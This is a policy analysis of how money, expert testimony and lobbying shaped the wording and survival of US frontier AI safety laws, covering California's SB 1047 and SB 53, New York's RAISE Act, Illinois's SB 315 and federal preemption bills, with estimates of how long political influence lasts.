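| Form of advice | Approximate cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| One more staff briefing | $2,000 | preparation and travel by an expert already on the payroll |
| One appearance at a hearing | $5,000 to $10,000 | 50 to 100 hours on the written statement, rehearsal and follow-up questions |
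| Comments on a draft bill | $10,000 to $20,000 | an expert and a lawyer for a week or two |
| A fellowship place for one year | $100,000 to $150,000 | stipend, health insurance, training and administration |
| A commissioned report | $500,000 to $1.5 million | staff and an expert panel for a year or more |
| One additional career in AI governance | $500,000 to $1 million | Neyman's guess |

Thorough reports can be expensive. When the OTA closed, its budget was about $22 million a year, and it had produced around 750 studies in 23 years. That suggests a cost of roughly $700,000 per study, or about $1.4 million at today's prices, although some of the studies were short and the budget had changed over time.

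Eric Neyman compared a donation to Alex Bores with other ways to influence AI policy. He guessed that training programmes for people interested in working on AI in the federal government lead a low double-digit percentage of participants into careers they would not otherwise have had. At $100,000 per participant, each additional career costs $1 million if the rate is 10% and $500,000 if it is 20%. The other participants either would have found such work anyway or did something else.

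Neyman called the figure a wild guess, and he was arguing that the donation was the better use of money. Nobody has checked it in the obvious way, by randomly assigning fellowships and following what happened to the applicants. The estimate also leaves out the value of fellows' work during the fellowship. A fellow who spends a year working for a member who is writing an AI bill may influence the bill more than a witness who speaks for five minutes, even if the fellow never works in government again.

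### The two parties use different science

The same evidence is unlikely to reach both parties. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang) traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 publications from ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Committees that passed from Republican to Democratic control cited an average of 196 more papers in the next Congress. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

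The parties often cited different papers. Of the papers that committees had cited at least twice, 31% were cited by both parties, compared with the 59% expected if party made no difference. The gap remained when documents had nearly identical titles. In one pair of think tank papers on the minimum wage, the left-leaning one cited research on how the policy affects different income groups, and the right-leaning one cited research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both.

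Committee documents include witnesses' written statements, so part of this difference comes from whom the chair invites. Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government. Among them, some 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, while 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely.

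A Republican majority is therefore likely to be harder to reach through academic research, but most Republicans in the survey did not reject it. Safety researchers who want their evidence to remain influential after a change of party control need advisers whom both parties will invite. Lerner found that think tanks position themselves ideologically to gain influence in Congress.

### AI witnesses in Congress

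Congress began seriously questioning AI experts about frontier models in 2023, after ChatGPT made those models famous. The hearings below show how the witnesses and their requests changed.

| Hearing | Main witnesses and their affiliations | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | Altman and Marcus wanted a federal agency to oversee powerful models; Montgomery wanted rules for risky uses |
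| Same subcommittee, July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) | safety testing and audits, secure chip supplies, a regulator, international coordination |
| Same subcommittee, September 2024 | former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member | protection for whistleblowers, outside audits, more disclosure |
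| Senate Commerce Committee, May 2025 | Altman, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | more electricity and data centres, light regulation |
| House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, May 2025 | Sean Heather (US Chamber of Commerce), Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Marc Bhargava (General Catalyst), Amba Kak (AI Now Institute) | the first three wanted to limit state rules; Kak defended them |

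In 2023 Altman suggested that developers should need a licence to build the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By then OpenAI's commercial position had changed, and so had control of the Senate. Democrats ran the committees for the first three hearings, and Republicans for the other two.

In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the Judiciary subcommittee, published a framework that included a licensing system run by an independent body. Witnesses had asked for a similar system that summer, but the senators may have already favoured licensing and invited them for that reason. Congress never voted on the framework.

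In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, held nine closed meetings on AI with more than 150 executives, researchers and advocates. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan based on what they had heard. It called for $32 billion a year in federal research spending and left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees. The meetings probably taught senators a good deal about AI, but they did not lead to a safety law.

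By July 2026 the FRONTIER Act included independent audits, which witnesses had been requesting for three years, but not the whistleblower channel that the former employees had wanted. The hearings don't deserve sole credit for the audits, because by then Illinois lawmakers had also adopted them and safety groups were lobbying for them.

### When experts disagree

Legislators can find a respected expert on either side of most questions about AI. In 2024, Bengio, Russell and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported California's SB 1047, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, also prominent researchers, opposed it. A legislator with no technical training could reasonably conclude that the science was unsettled and vote for whichever side her party or constituents preferred.

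More testimony may not resolve a disagreement like this, because much of the dispute is about forecasts and values. Legislators can still look for measures that don't depend on who is right. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may agree that companies should report serious incidents, and those reports would provide evidence for later debates. A commissioned panel with members from both sides can identify this common ground better than a hearing, where each witness has five minutes and a reason to stress the differences.

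### When interested companies pay the experts

Many AI witnesses work for companies that the proposed laws would affect. They often know things outsiders don't, such as how a developer tests its models, so excluding them would leave committees worse informed. But they choose what to reveal. Amodei's call for mandatory tests in 2023 would have bound his own company, which makes it more credible than a request for lighter rules. Critics reply that established companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than new competitors.

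Experts on both sides have financial interests. Li had founded the start-up World Labs with money from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the main opponents of SB 1047. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation helped to sponsor the bill, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have gained customers from it. He gave up his shares after critics pointed this out. Fellowships raise similar questions. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded work on catastrophic AI risk, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Supporters of such programmes answer that the offices choose their fellows and direct their work.

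Disclosure would help legislators judge these interests. House rules require witnesses from outside government to report federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not consulting fees from a private company. A committee can still ask about those fees. It can also invite former employees, who have inside knowledge and fewer reasons to protect the company, but they may have grievances or new employers, so their evidence needs checking too.

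### When nobody in the legislature will use the evidence

Good evidence achieves little if no legislator is willing to spend time on it. Zelizer found that briefings had the most effect on members already inclined to support a bill, and in Crowley and colleagues' trial, researchers worked with offices that had agreed to take part. Neither study suggests that an expert can win over a determined opponent.

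Organisations can respond by choosing the legislator before they choose the research. Bores used his influence with the leaders of the New York Assembly to bring the RAISE Act to a vote, and he could defend its technical details when opponents questioned him on the floor. An expert who spends twenty hours helping a sponsor prepare for those questions will probably affect the law more than one who spends them writing a report for every member. But the expert's work then depends on one person's career, and if the sponsor loses an election or moves to another committee, the expert has to find someone else who wants the help.

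## How the wording of the state AI laws was settled

Most of the documented changes to the frontier AI laws came from company lobbying and bargaining between governors and legislators. Expert advice had its clearest effect in California, where a commissioned report shaped part of SB 53. The bills' sponsors all won their seats before the first AI super PAC launched in August 2025, so AI campaign money did not put them in office. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, held safe Democratic seats in San Francisco and Manhattan.

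In the table, "probably" marks a route that public documents suggest but do not confirm.

| Case | Provision | Stage of change | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | new regulator removed, penalties narrowed | Assembly committee, August 2024 | lobbying, partly through technical comments on the text |
| California, SB 1047 | whole bill vetoed | governor, September 2024 | probably lobbying |
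| California, SB 53 | risk thresholds and a revenue test added | Assembly committee, July 2025 | technical testimony (the commissioned report) |
| California, SB 53 | outside audits removed | Assembly, September 2025 | probably lobbying |
| New York, RAISE Act | ban on releasing dangerous models dropped, fines cut by 90% | talks with the governor, December 2025 | lobbying and the threat of a veto |
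| Illinois, SB 315 | outside audits kept but delayed to 2028 | amendments, May 2026 | lobbying on both sides, and legislators' own research |
| Congress, 2025 | ten-year ban on state AI laws removed | Senate floor, July 2025 | lobbying, much of it by state officials |
| Congress, 2026 | three-year limit on state laws narrowed | between the public draft and the bill, June to July | probably comments on the draft and lobbying |

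### California's first attempt: SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, and the state could have sued them for large penalties before any harm occurred. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would also have set up a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly certification reports.

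On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Buffy Wicks, a letter offering to support the bill if legislators made every change the company listed. The company's main argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy, but applying the policy to a product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic therefore wanted each developer to decide what went into its own safety plan, and to share liability for any catastrophe that a poor plan had contributed to.

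This letter was both lobbying and technical testimony, because Anthropic was negotiating over a law that would bind it and had experience with safety testing that few legislators could match.

Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Some changes that Anthropic requested without success in 2024 matched the text of SB 53 a year later.

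| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the amendments | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | abolished, but another agency took over some of its powers | no such regulator |
| Before any harm, penalise only dishonesty, a missing or ignored plan, or imminent danger | fines only for harm or imminent risk, but the state could still seek court orders | fines for missing or false disclosures and for breaking the company's own framework |
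| Let courts consider the quality of a developer's plan when deciding whether it took reasonable care | adopted | no rule on liability |
| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing and models | removed | none |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | kept | none |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | 72 hours kept | 15 days |

Anthropic can't take sole credit for the changes, because others had asked for some of them too. According to Calvin, legislators removed the division after stakeholders worried about overheads, and dropped the pricing rules after start-ups and larger companies complained. Wiener said the amendments addressed industry leaders' core concerns and made adjustments for the open-source community, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

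A request is better evidence of influence when it closely matches the final wording. Anthropic had proposed that anyone who modified an existing model should count as its developer only after spending $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The amended bill set the threshold at $10 million.

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version it wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

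OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter on the same day opposing the bill and arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A letter like that doesn't give legislators specific changes to make, but it can help persuade a governor to veto a bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto and cited a letter to Wiener from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. Lofgren had written that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to because her committee dealt with AI.

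The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, according to Morgan Lewis (2024), and Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether developers used them in risky settings. That objection can't fully explain the veto, because he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. The lobbying against SB 1047 probably mattered, but no public document shows how much.

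### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outside experts assess models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also advised legislators not to rely on computing power alone when deciding which developers to cover.

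Wiener's new bill, SB 53, changed a great deal after the final report. The version the Senate passed in the spring contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener had added the whistleblower protections in late February, before the final report, so they can't have come from it. In July, he added the duties to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, which became the core of the law.

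The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then amended the bill, and its analysis linked the changes to the report. Developers would have to say what level of capability they considered dangerous, disclose when a model reached it, and document what they did in response. A new revenue threshold of $100 million, which legislators later raised to $500 million, would spare smaller start-ups. Developers would also have to say whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to do so.

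Legislators did not keep everything the report had recommended. AiNews reported that in early September they removed a provision that would have required outside audits. No public record shows who asked for the removal. Lobbying is the most likely explanation, since technology companies had opposed audits before, and City & State New York (2025) wrote that SB 53 became law after significant changes at the request of powerful AI developers.

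The signed bill followed the report's advice on disclosure, incident reports and coverage, but not on outside assessment. The governor, who would decide whether to sign the bill, had commissioned the report, so legislators could reasonably expect him to accept a bill that followed it. Most expert evidence lacks this advantage, which may have mattered as much as the quality of the report's arguments.

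SB 53 was also easier for companies to accept. Anthropic became the first large AI company to support it, KQED reported, and liked that it treated large and small companies differently. Anthropic also argued that without a legal requirement, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. Its endorsement came in September, after legislators settled most of the text, so it probably did more to help the bill get signed than to shape its wording.

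### What New York's governor changed

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025), the bill did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December, and she signed it after vigorous negotiations. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it in the next session. These "chapter amendments" give her far more control over the wording than she would have if she could only sign or veto.

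Hochul's opening offer was almost a copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York. She presented it as her best offer, but legislators refused to weaken their bill that much. Legislative leaders eventually won some improvements, but her draft remained the basis of the final text.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | Final text | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | banned | no ban | Hochul |
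| Developer's main duty | put appropriate safeguards in place | publish and follow its own safety framework | Hochul |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Hochul |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | those with revenue above $500 million | Hochul |
| Smallest number of deaths or serious injuries covered | 100 | 51 | probably a side effect of copying California |
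| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | probably kept at legislators' insistence |
| Dedicated state office | none | new office in the Department of Financial Services | probably legislators |

The last column is based mainly on comparing the texts. Wording in the final law that matches SB 53 probably came from Hochul's offer, while legislators probably secured the stricter terms. In her approval message, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough.

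Companies' requests to Hochul are less clear. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry that conflicted with the sponsors' wishes. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, thanked Hochul for the closer match with California. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that some safety advocates thought the amendments considerably weakened the bill. None of these accounts links a particular company to a particular clause. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

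President Trump issued his order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order may have strengthened the case for matching California's law, but she had already proposed that. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, introduced the agreed changes in January 2026. The Senate passed them 58 to 1, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

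In November 2025, while Bores's bill was still waiting for Governor Hochul's decision, Leading the Future had already announced that he would be the first target of its election spending. There is little sign that this weakened the sponsors, who rejected Hochul's first offer and ended up with a stricter law than she had proposed. Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, may have worried about technology donors, but that is speculation.

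### How the audit requirement survived in Illinois

Illinois legislators announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). They based it on the California and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a de facto national standard. But the bill also required outside audits, which neither of those laws did.

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected in committee on 20 May. Its representative said that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certification to guide them, the Daily Herald reported. This objection was more specific than OpenAI's to SB 1047, and legislators could respond to it.

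Members of a legislative working group looked into whether any firms could do the audits. Representative Daniel Didech said they found small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could, and were comfortable keeping the requirement. The Secure AI Project, a safety group that had helped sponsor SB 53, also supported the requirement.

Later amendments spelled out who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how auditors should protect company secrets. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. They made these changes in response to Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, so people who wanted stronger audits and people who wanted to limit the burden both influenced the text.

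The House then passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

It isn't certain why audits survived here after failing in California and New York. The clearest difference is that the industry was divided. The technology lobby fought hard, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it, so legislators didn't have to overcome two of the companies the law would affect most. The delay until 2028 also gave developers time to prepare and auditors time to develop standards. Concern about AI had grown since the earlier laws, too. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a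 model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

OpenAI has since suggested that Massachusetts, which was considering stricter rules, adopt a requirement similar to Illinois's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, supported the Massachusetts bill. A provision that is adopted in one state can set the minimum in the next, but it can also give opponents of a stronger rule an alternative to propose.

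### Congress's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed its ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate then linked to federal broadband money to comply with budget rules. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but Blackburn abandoned the deal and proposed removing the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Amodei later cited that vote when explaining why Anthropic had supported SB 53.

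Forty state attorneys general had opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors had asked Senate leaders to drop the ban. These officials were lobbying to protect their states' powers, and senators had an obvious reason to listen. AI companies and safety groups also lobbied, so the vote doesn't show how much either achieved. In December, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up.

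In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four other members from both parties released the Great American AI Act, Roll Call reported. The bill includes a three-year freeze on state laws. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought it was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later with a narrower preemption clause. Critics had asked for that, so the public draft probably let them influence the bill while its wording was still easy to change. The sponsors may also have needed a narrower bill to get enough votes. Some protections seem to have weakened at the same time. The June draft covered whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July bill had no channel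 for them.

### The draft bill Anthropic circulated

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, Reuters (2026) reported. The company also proposed independent safety tests for the most powerful models. It then put these ideas into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

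This is the kind of help Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy, because members of Congress had wanted to see Anthropic's proposals written as a bill. It also let the company choose the starting point for negotiations.

*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe the draft bill's main provisions. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly check developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

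Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws cover, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting but leave child safety and civil rights laws alone.

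Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. His criticisms, and those of the experts he quotes, concern four parts of the bill:

- **Evaluators.** They could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.
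- **Blocking a model.** The court would not defer to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had moved to Encode since working on SB 1047, pointed out that the bill did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a model available.
- **State powers.** State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order than it already was.
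- **Updating the rules.** With state laws overridden and no federal agency able to tighten the standards, only Congress could make them stronger.

Hashim gave the draft credit for good provisions on company security, and for covering containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied over the following days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and that preemption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. He said the company would revise the preemption section to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would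 be reluctant to pass a bill that limited neither state nor federal regulation.

He said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to block models quickly in an emergency, as they can act on urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but with safeguards against government abuse. The risk thresholds came from California law, and he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, but a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model before arguing about it. Anthropic had reason to fear that the government would misuse this power, since the Commerce Department's export controls had taken its models offline in June. Its critics worried more that a court would act too late.

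Anthropic promised to change the wording in response to the public criticism, before any member of Congress had introduced the bill. The criticism cost the critics very little, but they could respond only because someone leaked the draft. Companies and advocates show legislators many drafts that never become public, so the documented cases probably understate how much bargaining happens before a bill is introduced.

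Anthropic may also have delayed a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were writing. Sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the senators may have had other reasons to wait, including an election a few weeks away.

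## How long each kind of influence lasts

Helping elect a legislator may give a group an ally in office for ten years or more, while paying a lobbyist for a year gives it one year of lobbying, unless the lobbyist also gets a clause into a law. The measure in the first section divides the cost of a point by the years a provision stays in force, so how long influence lasts can matter as much as its price.

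### A simple model of survival

Suppose an effect survives each year with probability s, whatever its age. It lasts through its first year, reaches a second with probability s, a third with probability s², and so on. The average number of years it lasts is:

**1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − s)**

An effect lasts ten years on average if s is 0.9 and two years if s is 0.5. Raising s adds more time when s is already high. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a year, but an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten years.

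The model has a constant risk, but new laws are usually more vulnerable than old ones. It also leaves out what would have happened without the campaign. If a clause would have passed three years later anyway, the campaign added only three years of the clause, even if the law stays in force for fifty. A better measure compares the chance that the policy is in place after a win with the chance after a defeat.

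### How long a seat lasts

House members who seek re-election usually win. Brookings' *Congressional Elections* (2026) reports that 95.9% of them won in 2024, 94.0% in 2022, and 85.4% even in 2010, when Republicans gained 64 seats. Since 1900, however, an average of 11.6% of members have not sought another term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Careers* (2025).

An average of 83% of the House returned after each election from 2010 to 2024, counting every kind of departure. At that rate, a new member would serve about six two-year terms, and sitting members would average about ten years of service when a new Congress opens. The actual average in January 2025 was 8.6 years, so this estimate slightly overstates tenure. Senators averaged 11.2 years.

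| If every election were like | Share of House members returning | Average service of a new member |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86% | 14 years |
| the 2010–2024 average | 83% | 12 years |
| 2010 | 78% | 9 years |
| 2026 | 75% | 8 years |
| the average, but with no general-election defeats | 87% | 15 years |

The last row is a rough estimate for safe seats, where members usually leave by retiring, running for another office or losing a primary. Only 1.8% of members who sought re-election between 2010 and 2024 lost a primary.

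A group that wins a safe seat through a primary can lose it in a later primary. The 2026 elections were unusually hard on incumbents. ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026) reports that 37 House members lost in the general election, all from the Republican caucus. Another 11 lost in primaries, the second-highest number since 2014 according to Ballotpedia (2026). Seven of the 11 were Democrats, nearly all of whom lost to younger challengers.

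Parties usually hold seats for longer than individual members do. Most of the time one party wins every election for a given seat, according to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. House seats have mainly been won by the incumbent party*. The political scientists Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall, writing for LSE (2015), say that a candidate or party that barely wins is much more likely to win later elections than one that barely loses. They think a single result could influence policy for decades. This matters most in competitive seats, because in a safe-seat primary the party would have held the seat anyway. The effect of such a primary lasts only as long as the winner stays or her successor shares her views.

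### Whether members keep their early priorities

A member's long career does little for a group if the member loses interest in its issue. To test whether members act on the issues they campaign on, the political scientist Tracy Sulkin compared the television advertisements of 391 House candidates in 1998, 2000 and 2002 with what they did in the Congresses that followed, according to Good Authority, a political science site. In *Campaign appeals and legislative action* (2009), she reports that legislators followed through across 18 issues, though how closely depended on how they had talked about the issue.

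She told Chamberlain in an interview for the University of Illinois that her test counts any issue a candidate raised in an advertisement. That is a looser standard than keeping a specific promise. The test also covers only the first few years, so it can't show whether a member still cares about the issue in a fifth term.

The finding means that the content of AI-funded groups' advertisements matters. American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober did not mention AI, so voters could not have learned from it what he would do about the issue. Alex Bores campaigned on AI but lost. Sulkin found in earlier work that winners regularly take up their defeated challengers' issues. Micah Lasher's pledge on AI fits that pattern, though his record suggests he might have pursued much of the same agenda anyway.

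### From one seat to the next

A seat can also lead to higher office. Many senators served in the House first, and 16 House members ran for the Senate in 2026. But running for higher office usually means giving up the current seat. FiftyPlusOne's *House members keep losing their bids for higher office* (2026) identified 279 House members who left to run for another office from 1990 to 2024, and 83 of them (30%) failed to win their party's nomination. In 2026, only 11 of the 30 who tried got through their primaries, and seven won the office.

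State legislators face the same gamble. Bores gave up his Assembly seat to run for Congress, and Lasher is leaving the Assembly for the House, so New York's legislature will lose the RAISE Act's sponsor and one of its co-sponsors in the same month that the law takes effect. California limits its legislators to 12 years in total, which also limits how long anyone a group helps elect there can serve, but the laws that legislators write stay in force after they leave.

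### Why a narrow win can last for decades

In *How long do policy changes matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied close votes to measure how long policies last. He collected more than 800 state referendums since 1900 that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, then checked whether each policy was in force in later years. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote should be much like one that won 49.5%, so any large difference in what happened later probably comes from passing. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

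After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the defeated proposals passed within the first few decades, but few did after that. The gap between the two groups halved in about 50 years. After a century it was roughly 40 points, rather than the 25 that a constant rate of decline would have left. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy adds at least 100 years to its time in force on average. In reply to a reader's objections, he suggested using 50 to 100 years in practice.

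He thinks policies last because people stop paying attention to them. Referendums happen when interest in the subject is unusually high. Interest then falls, and few people care enough to reopen the question. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after seeing a policy work. Policies with large effects on public budgets lasted about as long as the rest, so the pattern isn't limited to trivial laws.

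Several of his findings bear on AI:

- Policies lasted somewhat less long if they had attracted a lot of news coverage or directly affected many people. AI now gets plenty of both, but a reporting deadline in a frontier AI law gets far less than data centres do.
- For taxes and for laws in Congress, where negotiators can settle on something in between, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.
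- Proposing a policy that nobody else would have proposed had about 50% more effect on later policy than pushing an existing proposal over the line. That supports the case for drafting new clauses, though the estimate rests on a strong assumption.

Laws passed by referendum may also last longer than ordinary statutes, because in some states, including California, legislators cannot freely amend a law that voters proposed and passed. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns for legislation, but in smaller samples that cover fewer years. Campaigners also sometimes try again after losing. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that towns where a land conservation measure barely failed went on to hold about half a referendum more, on average, than towns where one barely passed.

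### When legislators amend, cut or repeal a law

A law can stay in force while legislators change what it does. Christopher Berry and William Howell followed 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of major change or termination, and a 1% chance of termination. At those rates, about 90% of programmes would still exist after ten years, and about 63% would have survived without major change. The risk then fell, partly because interest groups and officials had built up around the programmes and defended them.

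The risk rose when control of Congress changed. When the previous majority lost 10% of its seats, spending on programmes fell by around 4% on average. Control changed in the November 2026 elections. Gioino (2026) notes in *Voters were sick of incumbents* that this was only the third time in 50 years that a party had lost both chambers at once. However, the new majority has no federal frontier AI law to cut.

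Outright repeals come in bursts. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, found that major repeals from 1877 to 2012 were most common when a united party took power after a long time in the minority. Party unity had a particularly large effect on the chance of repeal after Republicans won Congress in 1994. Tax laws and wartime laws were especially vulnerable. Some opponents keep trying for decades. Of the three repeal drives that Mayhew and Yan (2025) study in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, only the one against Prohibition succeeded. The other two targeted the Affordable Care Act and the section of the 1947 Taft–Hartley Act that lets states ban compulsory union fees.

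Congress amends laws more often than it repeals them, and the likelihood of amendment depends on who passed the law. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend laws passed by diverse coalitions than laws passed by a strong, united one. Divided government and disagreement between the two chambers also made amendment more likely. These findings conflict with the common belief that bipartisan laws last longest, although the study also counts amendments that strengthened a law.

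If a Democratic Congress passed a federal AI law in 2027 and President Trump signed it, the law would be the kind of bargain that later Congresses tend to reopen. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws while Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, which should make those laws more stable if the same pattern holds for states. New York still amended the RAISE Act within four months, but only to make changes already agreed with the governor.

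### Why lobbying needs paying for again

Lobbying for a bill that doesn't pass has little lasting effect. The FRONTIER Act's supporters, for example, must again secure a sponsor, a committee hearing and a floor vote in the new Congress. They can reuse some of their earlier work, such as the draft text and the list of members who liked it, but 110 House members will have left and the committee chairs will belong to the other party.

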